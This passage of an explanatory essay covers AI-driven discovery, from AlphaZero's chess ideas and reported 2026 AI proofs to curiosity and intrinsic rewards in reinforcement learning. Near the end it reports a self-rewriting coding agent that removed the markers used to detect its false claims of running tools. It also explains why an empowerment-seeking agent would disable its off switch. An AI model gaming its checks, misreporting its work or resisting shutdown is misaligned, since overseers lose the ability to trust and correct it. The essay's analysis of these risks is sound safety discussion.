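| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their total rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. One puzzle shows what they were learning. A grandmaster made the natural move of bringing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop somewhere else, which tempted the opponent to chase it away by pushing a pawn, and then brought it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left the opponent's king slightly exposed, so White could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better off. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice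 would lose. Players already knew about provoking a weakness, but this use of it surprised them.

The evidence that people learned these ideas is suggestive but thin. The study had only four players and no comparison group that studied other puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes one of the failures. The grandmaster had found AlphaZero's move in the first round, but later rejected a similar pawn advance because the opponent seemed able to keep its extra material. AlphaZero gave more weight to space and active pieces.

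AlphaZero therefore probably found ideas that people had not, and people could understand at least some of them. The study can't show that people could understand all of AlphaZero's ideas, because it selected concepts that could be taught to another program.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics also has a clear way to evaluate answers, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve some of its best-known open problems. These systems were language models trained first on human text and then with rewards, the approach Patel had proposed and Sutton had advised against.

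The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of a function describing how the prime numbers are distributed lie on one line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The work drew on decades of human research, and Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to prove the full hypothesis.

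Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis in November. It consists of millions of lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

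In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote the whole result in Lean. Scientific American reports that the AI used a technique called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed for this kind of problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been building on the same research, and a dispute over credit followed.

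Later in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The problem is to connect a set of towns, for example, with the cheapest possible network of cables. You can do this by repeatedly adding the cheapest cable that doesn't complete a loop, but sorting the cables by price takes time. The new algorithm makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the number of possible cables. For decades, nobody had found a method that did both. Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

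### What the proofs refute

These results show that training on a task can produce knowledge people lack. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to put in the training data, and rewards for solving other problems evidently helped produce a system that could find one. The results also suggest that a model that starts from human text can go beyond what people know.

The Context had made a version of that argument in June, maintaining that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mostly teaches a model to favour solutions it could already produce occasionally. A solution that the model would practically never produce can't earn a reward, so the model would need a separate search program to reach anything really new. This may be right about a single training run. But each step of a long proof may be fairly likely even if nobody has ever put the steps together, so a model that writes,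 checks and revises for long enough can reach a proof that it would never have written in one go.

Sutton's central argument still holds, because all of these systems had a goal and a way to tell whether they had reached it. He had also specifically allowed for mathematics. His advice against starting from language models looks much worse, since it would have ruled out the systems that made the discoveries. The results can't show how much human text, reward training and checking each contributed, because every system used all three.

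It seems quite likely that people could have found the Navier–Stokes proof without AI, since the technique was human and other mathematicians were working along the same lines. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved through 167 years of effort, so its proof is more likely to have been out of people's reach, though that isn't certain. Because Alpöge guided Claude, the proof also doesn't show what Claude could have done by itself.

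People don't yet understand the Riemann proof the way they understand most proofs. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans. According to Harrison Dupré, it took up more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. The difficulty is partly one of presentation. The first release had 17 million lines of code, but a version that appeared five days later had only 76,000, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The problem isn't limited to computer code. In August, Alpöge announced that he had settled an old question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling it "so poorly written".

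How much this matters depends on what people want from a proof. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and for those it is enough to know that the hypothesis is true. Someone who hoped a proof would explain why the primes behave as they do would have to wait until a person or a model could explain its main idea.

### Who decides what is worth finding?

People chose all of these problems, often after spending decades establishing that they were important. A proof checker can't establish importance. It would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it would also accept a proof that 2,317 + 4,502 = 6,819, and there are infinitely many true statements like that one.

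Checking results is getting easier. Anthropic has described using AI to translate the very long and difficult proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, and hopes this will reduce the work of evaluating new results, which can take years. This should help wherever the question is already precise, but it won't help much with a question such as what to study next in biology.

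Roberta Raileanu, who leads a team at Google DeepMind working on open-ended learning, thinks this is the main obstacle to automated science. According to Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), a report of one of her talks, she contrasts science with move 37 in Go, where the reward was given because a move either helps to win or doesn't. In science, no reward function defines progress, and deciding what counts as progress is a large part of the work. In *Superhuman Scientific Discovery*, the abstract of another 2026 talk, Raileanu says that current systems are very good at improving a score and at varying or combining existing ideas, but struggle to find their own research problems or make conceptual leaps. She gave both talks before the autumn's proofs, which are a reason to doubt that current systems struggle with conceptual leaps, but not that they struggle to find problems.

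She proposes combining reinforcement learning, where progress is measurable, with a search that also rewards novelty, variety and interest. Her reason is that stepping stones to a discovery can come from people with other aims, as the vacuum tube did for the computer. She would also train agents on the process of discovery. Her team's DiscoBench can generate more than 400 million small AI research tasks, such as designing a better loss function. So far, training on a larger number and variety of tasks has improved agents' results on tasks they had not seen.

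The tasks in DiscoBench come with scores, though, and novelty and interest are hard to score. Raileanu's stopgap is to let a language model judge interest, as *OMNI* did, but this has the same weakness as any evaluator that imitates human judgment. Sutton ends his talk by urging people to share their goals with AI so that it can take a full part in achieving them. That works for a mathematician who wants a proof, but not for a biologist who wants to learn something important about cells, because no one can turn that goal into a score.

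In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own research work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning-tree algorithm, averaged 65% against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are one organisation's judgements about its own kind of work, but they fit Sutton's account well. A model that stops at its first attempt has little variation to choose from, and one that prefers its own worse output evaluates badly. The same model can still be excellent at problems where a proof is clearly right or wrong.

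Even a good judge can't always tell which dead ends to keep. A reader of the Air Street Press report commented that a promising one may prove its worth only years later, when somebody combines it with something else. One response is to keep far more than anyone can justify at the time. This is easy in mathematics, where an unused lemma only takes up storage, but a laboratory that keeps an unpromising line of experiments going has to pay for people and equipment every month.

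## Should curiosity be a goal in itself?

A laboratory may keep funding an unpromising line of experiments because the results could be useful later. If the chance of a useful result is good enough and there is time to profit from it, this makes sense even for a laboratory run only for profit. Likewise, an AI agent might explore just because exploring helps with its task, and then its designers would not need to reward it for curiosity.

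### Exploring because it pays

Suppose a machine has two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever also gives the same reward every time, but before the first pull that reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Researchers call such problems bandits, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

An agent with only one pull gains nothing by trying the right lever, since both are worth 0.5 on average. With ten pulls, an agent that sticks to the left lever earns 5. If it tries the right lever first, half the time the lever pays 1, and the agent keeps pulling it and earns 10. The other half, it pays 0, and the agent switches to the left lever and earns 4.5 from the remaining nine pulls. The average is 7.25. The extra 2.25 is the value of the information, and an agent that plans for the highest total will collect it without any curiosity reward.

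More generally, if the right lever has a chance p of paying 1 and n pulls remain,

gain from trying it = ½ × [p(n + 1) − 1]

| Pulls left | Gain at even odds | Trying pays if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 10 | 2.25 | 9% |
| 100 | 24.75 | 1% |

So an agent with a long future should try some things that are very unlikely to work. It should also stop exploring when there is nothing useful left to find out, which in this example happens after one pull.

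But the agent has to know the odds, the possible payouts and the number of pulls, and it has to plan ahead. Suppose p is 0.4 and the agent considers only the next pull. It compares 0.4 with 0.5, pulls the left lever ten times and earns 5. If it also gets a bonus of 0.2 for pulling any lever whose payout it doesn't know yet, the right lever looks worth 0.6, so the agent pulls it and earns 6.7 on average, not counting the bonus.

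### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a theory of the best reward. They separate fitness, which measures how well an agent's life went, from reward, which is the signal the agent learns from. For an animal, fitness has to do with reproduction. For a machine, it could be whatever the designer cares about. The optimal reward is

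r* = the reward r that maximises the average of F(h)

where h is the whole history of an agent that learns from r in some environment, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and the average is over all the environments the agent might face.

They tested this with simulated agents on a grid of 36 squares, with boxes in two of the corners. An agent that opened a box with food in it had one step to eat before the food escaped. In one version, much like Tolman's experiment with late-fed rats, each agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held food only in the second half. Opening a box therefore did not improve fitness during the first 10,000 steps.

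The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave the agent a penalty of 0.05 for an ordinary hungry step, but only 0.01 for a hungry step with a box half open. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes long before there was anything to eat, and when food arrived they collected it at a nearly steady rate from the start. Agents with the best reward based only on eating had to learn at that point that boxes were worth opening.

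The agent's apparent play comes from a liking for opening boxes, not from general curiosity. The researchers found the reward that produces it by testing rewards in worlds where food always turned up in boxes. If food had turned up somewhere else, the same reward would have made the agent waste half its life. Natural selection could similarly favour, over many generations, animals that like whatever usually helps, while each animal learns for itself where to find it.

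The amount of reward matters too. In a companion experiment, water added nothing to fitness, but thirsty agents couldn't eat. The best of 3,240 reward functions gave agents a small penalty of 0.04 for each step they were thirsty. Some others led agents to put so much effort into avoiding thirst that they didn't eat often enough. A curiosity reward with too much weight could similarly distract an agent from its task.

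Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, looked at which agents such rewards help. Their agent hunted worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, and each time it ate a worm, another appeared in a different corridor. It planned a fixed number of steps ahead. Besides the reward for eating, it could get a bonus for neglected actions:

bonus = 1 − 1/c

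where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. An action it took there one step ago pays 0, and one it last took ten steps ago pays 0.9.

An agent that didn't look ahead at all acted at random whatever its reward. One that looked eight steps ahead, far enough to reach any worm, hunted as well as possible even without the bonus. The bonus helped agents that looked ahead fewer than eight steps but more than zero, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning would have.

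In a second experiment, the agent could plan practically without limit, but it couldn't see a worm until it stood on it, and it didn't keep track of where it had searched.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Gets reward only for eating | 0.009 |
| Gets reward for eating and for neglected actions | 74.5 |
| Remembers where it has searched | 115.3 |

The best reward weighted neglected actions at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147. With it, the agent ate more than 8,000 times as many worms as it did with a reward for eating alone. The bonus for neglected actions made up for a poor memory, though a good memory was better still. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward that differed from its designer's goal.

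### An appetite for surprise

Animals have limited foresight and memory, so this theory suggests that many of them should be curious by nature. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reviews the evidence that they are. Infants explore too soon after birth to have learned that exploring leads to food, which was an older theory's explanation for why animals explore. A signal that merely predicts food also loses its appeal when food stops following it, while the chance to explore doesn't. The researchers conclude that there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Eating serves survival more directly than exploring does, and other behaviours lie in between.

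*Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) gives a philosophical defence of the idea that curiosity is a desire for knowledge for its own sake, using examples from animals. Rats that had gone 24 hours without food explored fresh bedding before turning to the food in their cages. Octopuses touched food more when they were hungry, but handled plastic toys equally often whether hungry or full, which suggests that they weren't mistaking the toys for food. Rhesus monkeys gave up some juice to learn the result of a gamble, even though they couldn't benefit from knowing it.

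The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that an octopus can't want knowledge if it has no concept of knowledge. Nagel replies that the animal only needs to find surprise rewarding. Animals learn largely by correcting wrong predictions, so an animal that seeks surprise will tend to end up where it can learn. Because reality corrects the predictions, the animal tends to gain knowledge and not just any belief.

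Surprise here means that something violates an expectation. This is narrower than the surprise reward that gave 2.3 nats for every random digit on a screen. Someone who knows the digits are random doesn't expect any particular digit, so for Nagel, television static carries plenty of information but is not surprising.

According to Nagel, animals can gain knowledge without curiosity. A creature that wanted only food would still learn something whenever food wasn't where it expected. Curiosity speeds up this learning because one process in the animal keeps getting rid of surprises while another looks for more. The benefit can come much later. In one experiment Nagel describes, a noisy remote-controlled car chased rats around an arena with a hidden exit. Only rats that had grown up with toys and tunnels to explore escaped within three minutes.

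### Does a machine need it too?

*A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* separates three things that people call curiosity: a pleasure they value for itself, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours that help them learn how the world works. A capable AI will need the behaviours, but it won't necessarily have the drive or value discovery for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could be catastrophic, argue that an intelligent mind need not value curiosity for its own sake in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The hardest case they consider for their view is a person who notices an odd patch of dirt, digs for no good reason and finds treasure. A mind that didn't value curiosity in itself could still notice that idle digging has sometimes turned up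 something useful, and make it a policy to check odd patches whenever checking takes little effort. It might do this better than people do, because human curiosity is much older than science, and people often enjoy the story of an angry Thor more than the far more useful mathematics of lightning.

An agent may explore solely to reach some other goal. *Instrumental convergence* compares the mistake of assuming it must value exploration for its own sake to thinking that airline passengers must love buying plane tickets because they can't board without one.

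An agent that explores only because exploring is useful will eventually stop. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake and eat that forever. This would not be a mistake by its own standards, just as an agent that knows which lever is better makes no mistake by pulling it every time.

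People would find this a terrible future, and Yudkowsky (2009) agrees. *In Praise of Boredom* ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities. People may have come to like novelty because this taste helped their ancestors explore, but they now value novelty for itself, and Yudkowsky thinks they are right to. However, it is a mistake to assume that any intelligent machine will come to share this taste.

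The essayist Gwern Branwen goes further in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, arguing that curiosity is useful only if the world is unpredictable but still learnable, and if the animal can act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough to benefit. Gwern adds that plants are never curious and that the young are more curious than the old. The lever calculation predicts this difference with age, because older animals have fewer pulls left.

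Machines may escape some of these conditions. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. A robot cat, or "catbot", can start with a copy of a trained network and needs only to adjust to small differences in its body. A fleet of catbots can also pool its experience. Suppose 1,000 robots each get one pull at the same kind of two-lever machine, with even odds on the right lever. A robot gains nothing for itself by trying that lever, but if one robot tries it first and reports the result, the others earn an extra 0.25 each on average, or about 250 in total. Each robot could even act on a single theory until the robot succeeds or breaks, provided that a shared model learns from what happens.

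Individual robots may not need to be curious, but the fleet still has to try things. Gwern suggests that random variation, simulation and recordings of what people have already tried may be enough. But there are no recordings of places people have never explored, and random moves almost never reached the first reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, agrees that a capable agent wouldn't need a curiosity drive. An AI trying to invent a better solar cell would look for information because it had learned that this helps. Byrnes compares the drive to a special reward for keeping one's queen in chess. AlphaZero had no such reward, but by winning and losing games it learned when the queen was worth protecting.

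But an agent that starts from scratch hasn't learned any of this yet, and Byrnes thinks it will need a curiosity reward early in training, which its designers could probably turn off later. He also thinks curiosity alone would be badly aimed, because an agent might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the output of a simple mathematical rule, or in the shapes of clouds, and never take an interest in people or technology. In newborn babies, brain circuits that draw attention to faces and speech seem to help with this.

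The argument for an early drive fits the earlier experiments fairly well. In the nine-room maze, agents without curiosity never reached the rewarded room, and they were in much the same position as the agent that looks only one pull ahead. The argument is weaker for language models. Before its first action, a language model has read many accounts of people investigating things, so it may already have the habit that Byrnes's agent would need to acquire. But the language models that kept brewing the same easy potion didn't seem to use it much.

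Turning off a reward for exploration may not remove its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI rewarded for exploring early on might develop its own instincts and desires about information. Similarly, people's taste for novelty no longer depends on whether it helps them reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a smart enough AI to replace such a drive with a more efficient calculation, but an AI that had come to value discovery for itself might have a reason to keep the drive.

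Jacob Cannell, who also takes the brain as a guide to future AI, gives such drives a much bigger role. He thinks the brain learns mainly through curiosity and empowerment (how much an agent's actions can affect what happens to it), together with concern for others. Hunger and thirst can't drive most learning because they fade once the animal has eaten and drunk. Cannell explains the desire for social status as empowerment over other people, since someone with high status can influence what others do. Byrnes thinks evolution also gave people specific social instincts.

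Cannell considers intrinsic motivation both necessary and sufficient for a powerful agent in a complex world. The evidence that it is necessary is mixed, since curiosity bonuses made little overall difference across 60 Atari games. Empowerment also matched human play less closely than information gain did in the comparison of agents with people. Cannell acknowledges that result but suspects it may reflect how the researchers approximated empowerment.

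### When curiosity costs someone else

Suppose the levers are medicines. The first gives every patient half relief. The second either cures everyone, with a 40% chance, or does nothing. For the last patient who will ever have the disease, an agent that cares only about patients will choose the first medicine, because nobody can use the information from a trial. An agent with the 0.2 bonus for options with unknown results will choose the second, and the patient will be worse off on average.

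Byrnes gives a more gruesome example, in which a robot outside a burning house wants to save the person inside but is also very curious about how people behave when they are on fire. He concludes that curiosity works against safety, even if developers need it to make an AI capable.

Curiosity as a means can be dangerous too. If the agent expects to treat 1,000 patients with the disease, the formula favours trying any medicine with a better than 1 in 1,001 chance of being a cure. With odds near that threshold, the first patient would almost certainly get nothing instead of half relief. Medical ethics requires consent partly because a sum over future patients can justify treating the present one badly. An AI would need similar limits whatever its reason for exploring. But unlike an agent that is curious for its own sake, one that explores for its patients' sake has no reason to continue when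 there are no more patients to help.

Some people hope that a curious superintelligence would keep humanity around because people are interesting. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity. It's also doubtful that such an agent would treat people well while studying them. People study mice because mice are interesting, and the research often harms the mice.

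### Control for its own sake

An agent that seeks its own empowerment conflicts more directly with people. An agent that can bring about any of eight results has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If its owner switches it off at random half the time, before it can act, its choice affects the world only half the time and its empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. It would therefore gain 1.5 bits by disabling the switch, although nobody gave it a goal of survival. Money, passwords and people who follow its instructions would also increase its empowerment.

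Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep operating. Soares points out that you don't have to value survival for itself to avoid a truck on the way to fetch coffee, because you can't fetch the coffee if the truck hits you. That reason ends once the coffee is delivered, whereas an agent that wants options for their own sake always has a reason to get more. Cannell agrees that an agent with only intrinsic motives would be dangerous, and thinks designers should use such motives to get learning started, not as the final goal.

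One reply is to reward the AI for increasing someone else's empowerment, meaning that person's ability to control their surroundings. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed that an assistant should do this without having to guess what the person wants. For example, a robot that clears a corridor helps its owner reach whichever room the owner has in mind. The researchers also tested a simplified version with people flying a simulated craft.

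This seems much safer than an AI that seeks its own empowerment, but it has problems. A person who asks a robot to lock away the cigarettes wants fewer options. If two people need the same narrow corridor, clearing it for one may block the other. The measure also counts different results whether or not they are good, so giving a toddler the car keys would score very well.

Rewarding a robot for its owner's empowerment also protects the off switch only weakly. Suppose the owner can bring about 16 results, one of which is to switch the robot off. The owner then has 4 bits of empowerment, and disabling the switch would reduce this to log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits. This gives the robot a reason to leave the switch alone, but a gain of a tenth of a bit elsewhere would outweigh it. An explicit rule about the switch would be more reliable.

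### Searches that surprise their designers

Novelty search and its relatives raise a different worry, because no single agent in the search needs to have a goal. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued in 2020 that open-ended search has safety problems of its own, because the creativity that makes it useful also makes it hard to predict and control. Designers who allow only results they can foresee lose most of the reason to run the search, but if they allow anything new, a new way to cause harm counts as a success. In one harmless case, some agents on the simulated island discovered a way of throwing cubes that the designers hadn't known about.

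A filter for dangerous results, like the language model OMNI used to filter out boring ones, could still let some through because a search produces so many candidates. If 10,000 of them were dangerous and the filter missed one in 1,000, about ten would get through. The number could be higher, because a search that builds on whatever passes the filter will tend to collect the kinds of results the filter misses.

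This concern has already arisen in practice with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent by Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues that rewrites its own program. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, including some that aren't the best, and can build a new version from any of them. Its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate trial, the researchers asked it to fix a fault that made it claim to have run tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these false claims, although they had told it not to.

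The researchers noticed because they had recorded every change and could trace this one to its source. They also ran the system in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, and limited its running time. The same year, Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argued in a paper on responsible open-ended systems that developers need to build in such safeguards from the beginning, because a system that keeps changing can drift away from what its designers first checked.

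Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman's dilemma also applies to the sandbox. A simulated walker can stay inside its simulation, but a better coding agent is useful only if somebody eventually lets it work on real code. The developers then have to decide whether a version that no person designed is safe to use, and the search may have found ways around their tests.
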